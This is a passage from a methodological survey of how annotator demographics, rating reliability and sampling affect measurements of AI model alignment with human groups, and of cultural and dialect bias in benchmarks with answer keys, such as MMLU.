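Even with equal draws, the ceilings can differ, because some groups agree among themselves less than others. With one rating each, the ceiling for Social Chemistry would be about 0.71 for native speakers of English and 0.63 for everyone else. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 Americans how likely people were to describe a woman, a man or a nonbinary person with phrases such as "a defined jawline". Each phrase got about 17 ratings per gender, yet the ratings were most reliable for women and least reliable for nonbinary people. The researchers plotted these ceilings beside the models' correlations, so readers can see how much of a low score is due to the model rather than to unreliable ratings.

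Drawing equal numbers of annotators from each group also wastes data when one group is much larger than another. Researchers can instead compare each group with equally large random sets of annotators. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, did this with 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 112 people from ten groups defined by race and gender. They shuffled the demographic labels 5,000 times and recorded how well GPT-4 matched each shuffled group. If a real group's score fell outside the range of scores for its shuffled versions, group membership would probably matter.

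None of the ten did. But random groups the same size as the group of Latina women scored anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64, so a real gap of 0.1 could easily have gone unnoticed, even with about 11 raters per group on every conversation. Earlier work had found significant differences between these groups' ratings in the same data. A dataset can therefore be large enough to show that groups disagree but too small to show which group a model matches better. Three commercial models failed *AltRA-Test* for Latinx annotators on these same conversations, so that finding also rests on a small group.

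### Differences between groups other than size

Even with many raters, groups may differ for reasons that have little to do with demographics. They may have labeled different items, or one group may happen to include more people who take offense easily. Alipour and colleagues tried to separate these explanations.

Their comparison of averages has the same problem. The only gap that was consistent across all five datasets was between White and Black annotators, and White annotators outnumbered Black annotators in all five. Unequal ceilings alone would tend to produce a gap in this direction. The significance test they used does not rule this out, because it checks whether two correlations differ, not why. Applying the same rough correction as before to the 2023 study's ratings, with that study's alpha and rating counts, reduces GPT-4o mini's gap between White and Black annotators from 0.25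 to between 0.01 and 0.09, depending on how the ratings were distributed. But group size can't explain everything, since in one dataset the model matched Hispanic annotators slightly better than White ones, although Hispanic people made up under 7% of the annotators.

The second part of the study avoids the problem, because it predicts whether a model chose the same label as one individual annotator and involves no group averages. The statistical model included three alternative explanations:

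- **Difficulty:** how evenly annotators' labels for a post were spread over the possible answers.
- **Sensitivity:** how offensive an annotator found a post compared with the other people who labeled it.
- **Agreement:** how close an annotator's label was to the average of their own gender or ethnic group.

AI models chose the same label as annotators less often on difficult posts, and more often when the annotator was sensitive or close to their group's average. Difficulty had the largest effect. After adjusting for all three factors, the odds of a match were about 11% lower for Black annotators and about 12% lower for Asian annotators than for White annotators. Models and annotators matched about 60% of the time overall, so each difference amounts to roughly three percentage points.

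If a post has only one Black annotator, that annotator matches the Black average perfectly by definition. The measure of agreement therefore overstates agreement in small groups, which may be part of the reason the disadvantage for Black annotators grew after the adjustments.

The 2025 version by Alipour and colleagues adds a third model, Solar-10.7B, and again finds a consistent gap only between White and Black annotators. Together with the evidence from equal draws, this makes a fairly strong case for a real racial gap in how models judge offensiveness, though a smaller one than the raw correlations suggest.

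A team that collects its own ratings can have every group rate the same items, so that no group gets harder ones. Sensitivity is harder to control, because it may be particular to the people recruited or typical of their group, and the team can only tell which with a larger sample.

### How many annotators are enough

Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of ratings per item needed for a chosen reliability R: k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)). A ceiling of 0.95 means a reliability of about 0.90. Reaching it takes about 9 ratings per item if the reliability of a single rating (ρ) is 0.5, about 19 if it is 0.33, and about 37 if it is 0.2. Each group has to reach this reliability separately, so groups whose members disagree most with each other need the most annotators. Latin American volunteers, whose alpha was 0.33, would have needed to give about 5,700 ratings of the 300 actions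 instead of 281.

Using fewer items is cheaper because it requires no extra ratings. The same 281 ratings could have covered 56 actions five times each, which would have raised the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.84. The correlation would be less certain, though, because it would be based on fewer items. Spreading a small group's ratings over hundreds of items, as the 2023 study did, makes the group look worse aligned than it is.

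*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) estimates that about 20 annotators per item are needed for a related question, whether a demographic group explains why opinion on an item is polarized. Its measure of polarization compares the second peak in the counts of each answer with the highest one. The measure is 0 if the answers have a single peak and 1 if they form two equally high, separate peaks. In a simulated example, a misogynistic comment scored 0.62 among all annotators but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so most of the split was between women and men.

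The researchers then tested whether some grouping of annotators could always explain a split. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, they tried every subgroup of three or more people. For some comments, every subgroup was still polarized, so no characteristic of those annotators, recorded or not, could explain the disagreement. They suggest that the sample lacked the annotators needed to explain it. But with only five ratings on a scale, scattered answers can look like separate peaks by chance.

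More items can't make up for having few annotators on each. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the two comments gives both groups the same mix of high and low ratings, which hides their disagreement. The researchers therefore measure polarization for each comment, then average the results. They compare each group's result with those of random groups of the same size, much as Movva and colleagues did.

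To find out how many annotators this takes, they drew samples of different sizes and measured how much the estimates varied from draw to draw. The variation fell quickly at first and only slightly after 20 annotators. Twenty is a sensible number to plan for, but the evidence for it is limited. Only two of the datasets had that many annotators per item, both consist of chatbot conversations, and most of those conversations were not polarizing. Twenty is also the total number of annotators per item, not the number from each group. If a minority makes up a tenth of the pool, 20 annotators will include about two of its members, and the polarization measure can't be calculated for two people. A team interested in that minority has to recruit its members deliberately.

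The paper's results for particular groups are harder to use. Ethnicity and gender were linked to polarization in most of the datasets, but the largest effect, for transgender annotators, is based on 31 observations. The paper is also inconsistent about what a positive score means. Under its formula, a group scores positive when it is more divided internally than a random group would be, but the text describes a positive score as disagreement with other groups.

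### When both groups are reliable but judge different things

More ratings reduce noise, but they can't show that two groups understood the task in the same way. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries. Its correlation with the experts, averaged over the four qualities, was 0.55, compared with 0.04 for the crowdworkers.

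Noise in the ratings cannot explain this gap. For coherence, the average rating had a reliability of 0.79 among the experts and 0.83 among the crowdworkers. Correcting for noise raises the model's correlation with the experts' coherence ratings from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers' at 0.03. A weak model does not explain the gap either. Between the smallest version of the model and one 64 times its size, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did.

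The experts and crowdworkers were apparently responding to different things. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which depended more on the news article being summarized. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, but their ratings were almost useless for the collection's purpose of deciding which system wrote better summaries.

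Narayanan could not identify the cause. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. The cause of a gap between demographic groups can also be uncertain. If one group takes "offensive" to mean "rude" and another "hateful", both can give highly reliable ratings, but the gap between their scores will reflect the wording of the question as much as their values. Asking a few people from each group to explain their ratings in a pilot study is an easy way to find out whether the groups interpret the question differently.

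## What a demographic group's average rating can represent

If a team collects enough ratings that noise no longer affects its group averages, those averages accurately show how the groups in the sample differ. They don't show how a particular member of a group judges, and they may not hold for members who did not take part.

### Why an average does not describe individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's view from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this need not be true of any particular White annotator.

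In an invented case, 100 people from each of two groups rate how offensive a post is:

| Rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not offensive) | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 23 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 |
| 4 | 20 | 23 |
| 5 (very offensive) | 10 | 13 |
| **Average** | 2.75 | 2.96 |

Group B finds the post more offensive on average, but we could pair 93 of the 100 people in group A with someone in group B who gave the same rating. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from B would give the higher rating 44% of the time, the person from A 35% of the time, and they would tie 21% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the probability that the person from B gives the higher rating is 0.55.

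Ratings from real demographic groups can overlap heavily. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) asked 637 people to rate how harmful they found AI-generated images, using 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher rating than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.503 between the youngest and oldest raters. All these differences were statistically significant, but knowing a rater's gender or age would hardly improve a guess about their answer.

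### How to split the variance of ratings

To find out how much group membership matters across a whole dataset, researchers divide the variance of the ratings into parts. They use a mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item effect + group effect + annotator effect + residual

The item effect is how far everyone's ratings of that item lie above or below the average. The group effect is how far people with the annotator's demographic traits typically rate above or below the average, and the annotator effect is the annotator's own tendency to rate high or low. The residual is everything else, including an annotator's reaction to a particular item. The model is called "mixed" because it estimates each group difference separately (a fixed effect), but estimates only how widely items and annotators vary (random effects). If the parts are independent,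 their variances add up to the total variance, so each part's share can be expressed as a percentage.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted a version without the annotator effect to ten datasets. Two of them contain the LabintheWild ratings that Santy and colleagues collected. These are five of the ten:

| Ratings | Known about annotators | Share from annotator traits | Share from texts | Unexplained |
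|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabintheWild, actions | Demographics | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| LabintheWild, posts | Demographics | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Social Chemistry, original annotators | Demographics | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| A 2021 toxicity dataset | Demographics, attitudes, behavior | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

Annotator traits never explained more than 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The demographic gaps in the 2023 study are therefore far smaller than the differences between texts and between individuals. For comparison, demographics, attitudes and behavior together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. The shares for annotators are probably somewhat too low, because the model omits interactions among traits and between traits and texts.

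*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes English and Spanish tweets that six people each had labeled as sexist or not. Its estimates imply that differences between tweets account for about 79% of the variance, differences between annotators for 13% and residual error for 8%. The variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and this type of model for yes-or-no labels has a fixed residual variance of 3.29. The paper instead reports about 92% for tweets and attributes the other 8% to demographics and residual error. But the 92% is the total for tweets, annotators and language, and the 8% contains no demographic effects. The 13% for annotators means that people with the same demographic traits differ consistently in how readily they call a tweet sexist.

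*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot. Features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. Individual rating habits mattered more than these figures suggest. When GPT-4.1 was given a person's own ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 25 when it was given everyone's average ratings instead.

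In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of harmful language and combined annotators' traits with hundreds of features of the texts, such as the number of slurs. Their method pulls small or uncertain effects toward zero, so only the clearest remain. In two of the datasets, including POPQUORN, no annotator trait had a remaining effect on its own.

An earlier analysis of POPQUORN did find demographic effects, but its model had no term for differences between individual annotators. POPQUORN's 262 annotators gave about 50 ratings each, and a model without that term treats all 50 as separate evidence about the person's group. A few unusually strict people can then create an apparent group difference. The same caution applies to the gaps that later studies measured with POPQUORN. But Maurer and colleagues' method is deliberately strict, so an effect that disappears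 under it may be small rather than absent.

### Why a small share of variance can still matter

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) describes a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. A developer relying on a majority vote would reach opposite decisions depending on which group rated the conversation.

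Yet race would explain only about 12% of the variance in ratings of this conversation if the groups were equally large. Each group's rate lies 17 percentage points from the midpoint of 53%, so the variance between groups is 0.17², or 0.029. The total variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. Shares of variance depend on the square of a gap, so they make gaps look small. For an item that splits people evenly, a gap of 10 percentage points between two equal groups explains just 1% of the variance.

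The share shrinks further across a whole dataset. If one conversation in 20 produces a gap this large and the rest produce none, race explains about 0.6% of the total variance. A single race effect fitted to all conversations would explain only about 0.03%, because it averages the gap with the 19 conversations that have none. A team should therefore look for group differences on the items that concern a group, as well as overall.

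Differences between groups can also cancel out in an average across topics. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a post was about with annotators who didn't. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

Averaging over many people also makes small differences between groups easier to detect, as Wang and colleagues point out. If group membership explains 2% of the variance in single ratings of an item, it explains about half of the variance in averages of 50 people from the same group, because individual differences largely cancel out.

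Rastogi and colleagues tried to count how many decisions would change if the raters came from a different ethnic group. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images chosen as possible examples of bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Each image had only about six ratings per ethnic group, so repeatedly drawing five mostly returns the same people. Repeating the count with randomly shuffled groups would show how many such images to expect by chance.

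### Differences that appear only in combined categories

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe how people who belong to more than one group, such as Black women, can have experiences that no single group's experience explains. In rating data, this means that the effect of one trait on a person's ratings depends on their other traits.

Much of the evidence comes from DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe answers. It includes the 350 conversations that Movva and colleagues used to test GPT-4. A rater's overall verdict on one of these 350 was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation (*DICES Dataset*, 2023).

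In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured how much members of each demographic group in DICES share a perspective. They calculated agreement within the group using Krippendorff's alpha, then divided it by the group's agreement with outsiders, calculated using a version of alpha for pairs of raters from different groups. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

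| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |

An average for all White raters describes neither White men nor White women well. White men agreed with each other, largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, while White women agreed more with people outside their group than with each other. Neither gender nor age showed a significant effect on its own. But these groups are tiny, and of the five combined groups in the table, only White men's ratio remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

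Homan and colleagues analyzed a larger part of DICES, with 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. Their mixed-effects model let the effect of race vary with gender, age and education. Race made no clear difference by itself, but women reported more safety problems than men among White and South Asian raters, and fewer among East Asian raters. Averaging across ethnic groups partly cancels these differences between women and men.

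The combined categories barely improved prediction, though. Demographics and data collection phase together explained 28% of the variance when the model treated traits separately and 30% when it combined them. The phases used different raters and partly different conversations, so neither figure measures the effect of demographics alone. Some estimates are also too uncertain to use. The estimated odds that Indigenous raters without a college education would report a problem were 3.1 times those of White raters, but the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 15.7, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters in total.

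Rastogi and colleagues designed their study to avoid such small groups. They recruited similar numbers of people for each of 30 combinations of gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. On the same agreement ratio, Black raters scored about 1.4 in the youngest age band and about 1.3 in the middle one, while the youngest band as a whole scored 1.04. Combined categories therefore matter in a balanced sample too. Unlike in DICES, White women agreed more among themselves than White men did, scoring 1.14 against 1.02. The tasks differed, since one study used conversations and the other images, but a team can't take a list of important combinations from one dataset and apply it to another.

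Maurer and colleagues found that, in a hate speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Comparing ratings by age alone would mix these opposite patterns.

Adding traits quickly becomes expensive. Thirty combinations of traits with about 20 people each require 600 people, and one more yes-or-no trait doubles that number. A team can start with a pilot study that has a broad sample rate the same items, then recruit more people for the combinations that seem to matter. It should confirm any finding with new annotators, because comparing dozens of combinations will usually turn up some differences by chance.

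### Attitudes and experience compared with demographics

Demographics may predict ratings only because they are linked to beliefs and experiences. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues tested attitudes directly. According to Maurer and colleagues, the study found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic.

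Newer work mostly supports the idea that a person's views predict their ratings better than their demographics do. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used a language model to write short descriptions of each rater's values. These profiles predicted ratings better than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded both. The exception was a collection of opinion surveys, where party affiliation was highly predictive. The profiles had an advantage in this comparison, however, because the language model wrote them from examples of the same person's ratings. Combining profiles with demographics generally worked best.

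Questionnaires give a fairer comparison. In the study by Li and colleagues, experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of high harm ratings, while race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not identified as separate predictors. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of one international dataset into two similar halves, the only trait that mattered by itself in both halves was how much importance a person placed on protecting vulnerable people. In another dataset, the best predictors were annotators' views on whether a comment was fine to see and whether it should be removed. Those views are so close to the toxicity rating itself that they explain little about why people disagree.

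Attitude questions don't guarantee better predictions. In the three Hu and Collier datasets that included attitudes, annotator traits explained 3.6%, 4.5% and 10.6% of the variance, compared with 0.5% to 9.7% in datasets with demographics alone. The type of experience may also matter. Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 people in which those who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to call posts toxic.

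Even where attitudes predict ratings better than demographics do, they can't replace demographics in a fairness check. In the study by Li and colleagues, annotators who weren't straight reported more experience of online toxicity. If that experience makes them rate posts as more harmful, a statistical model that includes experience may show no separate effect of sexual orientation, but a filter that ignores their judgments would still serve them worse. A team should use group averages to detect such a gap, and questions about attitudes and experience to explain it.

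### Who is missing from the sample

People who answer online differ from people who don't. LabintheWild's volunteers chose to take a quiz about AI and morals, and paid annotators chose to join a platform and accept a task. Suppose 60% of a group finds a post hateful, but those people are half as likely as the rest of the group to sign up to read such posts. Then only 43% of the sample will call it hateful. More annotators won't correct this, and neither will quotas for age, gender or race, because the missing people belong to the same demographic groups as those who took part.

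People without internet access are absent from nearly all of this research. Among the datasets that Hu and Collier compared, only the voting survey is listed as using face-to-face interviews. Leaving out people who are offline matters more for a system that a government or hospital uses to serve everyone than for a filter whose users are all online, although posts can also harm people who never see them.

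Researchers also can't compare groups they didn't record or recruit. LabintheWild recorded ethnicity only for volunteers in the United States, yet *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) divides the annotators of posts into 296 White and 766 "non-White" people. The "non-White" group probably includes many people whose ethnicity wasn't recorded, some of whom may be White. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only men and women, so their averages can't describe nonbinary people.

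Merging small groups creates a similar problem. Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one person who chose "other" and two who preferred not to answer into one group, which protected their privacy. Their model estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give a conversation a rating other than "safe", but that estimate doesn't represent any actual community.

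Even a well-balanced sample can be unbalanced on particular items. In the hate speech dataset that Maurer and colleagues studied, posts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. This assignment accidentally linked religion with spelling. Assigning items at random within each group would make such accidents less likely.

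### What a sample of annotators can support

A group's average rating supports a claim about the people sampled, the items they rated and the question they answered. For example, about 16 of 23 Black raters in the United States reported at least one of 16 possible safety problems in the conversation about the lynching tree. It would take much more evidence to conclude that Black Americans find chatbots less safe than White Americans do, because the conversations came from people trying to provoke bad answers and one conversation cannot represent all of them.

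Recruiting different raters can change the result. In the dataset that Maurer and colleagues split, only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both halves, even though the raters in each half had similar demographics and rated the same items. Some effects may have fallen just short of the detection threshold in one half, but a team that had recruited only that half or the other could not have known which effects would recur.

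Group differences in ratings also depend on the question asked. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful other people would find an image, instead of how harmful they found it themselves, the probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The corresponding probability for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. A company that asks annotators to predict other people's reactions may therefore see smaller group differences than one that asks for their own.

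To make a broader claim, a team has to vary whatever the claim generalizes over. To claim that a filter fits Black users in the United States, for example, it needs posts sampled from those users' feeds, Black annotators recruited in more than one way, and a rating question that matches the decision the filter makes.

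## How to look for design bias in tasks with an answer key

Many language tasks come with an answer key, the set of answers that a dataset treats as correct. A multiple-choice exam has one right option per question, and a speech recognizer's transcript should match what the speaker said. Such tasks seem to leave little room for anyone's viewpoint, but people still chose the recordings, wrote the questions and decided which answers to accept. A team can look for the effects of these choices in three steps:

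1. Find out whose language the inputs are in, and compare the system's accuracy across groups of speakers or writers.
2. Tag the items by topic, and count how many require knowledge of a particular place or culture.
3. Have people from the groups the system will serve answer the questions themselves, and examine the items on which they disagree with the key.

It makes sense to start with language, because a system that mishears or misreads a question will probably get it wrong whatever the topic.

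### Whose language the inputs are in

Early studies compared how accurately tools handled text by writers of different ages and genders. In 2015 Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard reported that part-of-speech taggers, which mark each word as a noun, verb and so on, were more accurate on text by older writers than by younger ones. In 2019 Garimella, Banea and colleagues labelled Wall Street Journal articles in a standard training collection by the writer's gender, then tested taggers and dependency parsers, which work out the grammatical links between words (*Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*). Their parser did best on men's sentences when trained only on men's sentences, and best on women's sentences when trained on a mixture. Some of the differences were only about 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers reported no significance tests.

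The parsing result did not replicate when Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, rebuilt the parser and trained it six times on each set of sentences. Training on women's sentences worked best for women's sentences, and training on a mixture worked best for men's, by a small margin. Every version of the parser was most accurate on women's sentences.

Go and Falenska traced this last pattern to sentence length, since longer sentences are harder to parse. To get equal numbers, the original study had matched each woman's sentence with a man's sentence whose length differed by no more than 15%. Men's sentences were on average 0.24 tokens (words or punctuation marks) shorter than women's before the matching and 3.19 tokens longer afterwards. The collection had nearly three times as many sentences by men, so the procedure could probably keep choosing men's sentences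 near the upper length limit. Anyone who balances a dataset this way should compare the groups' sentence lengths again afterwards. Go and Falenska did not rerun the tagging experiments, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the 2019 result for taggers.

Social class has received less attention, although linguists have long known that it affects speech. In the 1960s, William Labov asked staff in New York department stores where to find items he knew were on the fourth floor, and counted how often they dropped the r's in "fourth floor". Staff in more prestigious stores dropped fewer. *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024) cites later evidence that vocabulary and style also vary between classes, and argues that developers should consider class as a variable.

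In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of software on 95,000 utterances from 19 films and television series, including *The Wire* and *The Crown*. They chose scripted characters partly because real people's class is sensitive information. Three speech recognizers made fewer errors on American shows about higher-class characters, and on shows with mostly white characters.

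For language models, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model rates a text. They concluded that lower class goes with higher perplexity, but the averages don't fall steadily as class rises. For the model Mistral-7B, average perplexity was 295 for lower-class shows, 443 for those mixing lower and middle class, 253 for middle-class and 288 for upper-class.

The researchers couldn't reliably tell which character was speaking, so they assigned a class to each show as a whole. *Arrested Development*, a comedy, supplied all the dialogue for upper-class white Americans. A gap between classes could therefore reflect a difference in genre or scriptwriter, and it's impossible to tell which from one show, even with thousands of lines.

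The evidence from four popular grammar correction tools is also mixed. All four made the smallest changes to dialogue from upper-class shows. The researchers also report that the tools corrected lower-class characters more often, but this compares counts of corrected utterances, and the collection has more than twice as many utterances from lower-class shows as from upper-class ones.

The individual corrections are more convincing. One tool changed "off the skag", where "skag" is Scottish slang for heroin, to "off the grid", which changes the meaning. It also changed "my family are", which is normal in British English, to "my family is". Neither original phrase was a mistake. A team can look for such errors cheaply by asking speakers of a dialect to read a few hundred corrections.

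A team could measure class differences more reliably by recruiting speakers who report their own background and having them all read the same text. This would remove differences in scripts and subject matter, so any remaining gap would come from accent, recording conditions or reading style. To test vocabulary and grammar, the team would need a second set of recordings in the speakers' own words.

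### Which topics the items cover

MMLU is a widely used English test of knowledge, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages, but a Yoruba translation still contains the questions about American law.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how common such questions are. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 people tag those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect to answer correctly. At least three people reviewed each question, and a tag counted if at least half of them applied it.

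| Subject area | Questions checked | Needing local knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| **All** | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian culture and 1.1% about African culture. The United States accounted for 73.9% of the questions about Western culture.

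Whether this is a problem depends on what the test is for. The questions suit a tutoring product for American schools, but a high score on them shows little about how well a model would help students in Lagos with Nigerian history. A team can run the same check on its own test and compare the result with the places its users live in or ask about.

The people who tag the questions should come from several cultures. Someone who grew up in the United States may not notice that a question assumes American knowledge, because that knowledge feels general. Singh and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about a subject called Moral Scenarios, even though its instructions specify moral standards in the US.

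A fair comparison of a model's scores on the two kinds of question would use questions from the same subject. In the full test, the 14 models were on average more accurate on questions needing local knowledge, but most of these questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models did better than in science and medicine. Singh and colleagues also released a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language. On that version, the mid-size and large open-weight models they tested did worse on the questions needing local knowledge.

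The researchers also found that the ranking of models changed more on questions that need local knowledge. Compared with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, models moved a total of 7.3 positions per language on these questions and 3.7 on the rest. Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the two sets. Questions that need no local knowledge make up 72% of the total, so the ranking on them is bound to resemble the overall one, while scores on the other 792 questions are noisier. The team could repeat the comparison with random sets of 792 questions to see how much culture matters.

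Poor translation can also lower a model's score. Professional annotators who reviewed machine translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish edited 38.5% of them on average. Without such a review, a team could mistake errors caused by bad translation for gaps in the model's cultural knowledge.

The alternative to tagging a translated test is to write a local one. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes INCLUDE, a benchmark built from local exams that cover regional history, culture, politics and geography. Local exams avoid importing American topics, but their difficulty varies between countries. If a model scores 80% in Greek and 70% in Turkish, the Greek exam may have been easier. Translated tests are more useful for comparing languages on shared subjects such as mathematics, and local exams for measuring a model's knowledge of a place.

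### Whose knowledge the answer key assumes

A question about something familiar everywhere, such as when night begins, can have different answers in different places. In *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, Shwartz (2022) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy when five parts of the day start and end. The workers largely agreed on morning and noon, and less on afternoon and evening. On average, night began at 6:59 pm for Americans, 6:22 pm for Italians, 4:49 pm for Indians and 3:16 pm for Brazilians.

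Many Brazilian workers explained that Portuguese uses one word, *noite*, for both evening and night. That should make *noite* start earlier than "night", but the average answer of 3:16 pm is too early to be believable, and the averaging may have caused the error. If four in five people said 7 pm and one in five said midnight, counting midnight as hour 0 would give an average of 3:12 pm. A team collecting times should use the median or look at the full spread of answers.

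The study also shows how an answer key can come from the wrong people. Shwartz checked times that software had inferred from Hindi text against the Indian workers' answers, but only 16% of those workers were native Hindi speakers, and more than twice as many spoke Tamil.

An answer key for a whole country can also hide differences between groups within it. *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (2018) compared when people tweeted greetings. In the United States, the average "buenos días" came at 8:09 am and the average "good morning" at 8:33 am. The researchers suggest that Spanish speakers more often have low-wage jobs that start early.

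Such assumptions also affect natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the first sentence is "Maria called at 7 pm" and the second is "Maria called at night". A Brazilian may say the second follows, because *noite* includes 7 pm, while an English speaker who calls 7 pm "evening" may say it doesn't. Questions about what people eat for breakfast or whether guests take off their shoes can cause the same problem.

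The usual ways of building a key can hide these disagreements. In CommitmentBank, a collection of inference items, annotators rate on a seven-point scale how certain a speaker is that something is true. When researchers turn these ratings into an answer key, they give an item a label only if at least 80% of the ratings support it. If a minority makes up 15% of the annotators and all of its members disagree with everyone else, the item still gets the majority's label. If the minority makes up 25%, the item gets no label. In both cases, the key leaves out the minority's answer.

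A team can instead publish a separate key for each population, or accept more than one answer, as Shwartz did. When the workers' time ranges overlapped, Shwartz counted a prediction for a given minute as correct if it matched any of the overlapping ranges. Accepting several answers is fairer but makes a test easier, so scores are not comparable between a language with many overlaps and one with few.

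For some questions, such as what a writer felt, one person knows the answer better than any annotator. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) used 1,001 descriptions of events that writers of known gender had linked to an emotion. Five annotators read each description, with the emotion word removed, and chose from seven emotions. They got 27.8% wrong when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman. If a team used the annotators' choices as its answer key, the key would contain more errors about men, and a model could score well by repeating them. Automatic classifiers also made more errors on men's texts. They may have learned these errors from annotators' labels, but men may also describe their feelings less explicitly, which would make their texts harder for both people and software.

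### Different views and unequal schooling

When a group's answers differ from the key, the group may see the matter differently, its members may have made mistakes, or the key may be wrong. The POPQUORN dataset, used in several newer studies of offensiveness ratings, includes examples of all three. Pei and Jurgens collected its 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people in the United States, recruited to match the population by sex, age and race (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023).

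| Task | Items | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how offensive a Reddit comment is | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Answer a question by highlighting part of a passage | 1,000 | 459 | 4,576 |
| Rewrite a work email to be more polite | 1,429 | 257 | 2,346 |
| Rate how polite an email is | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |

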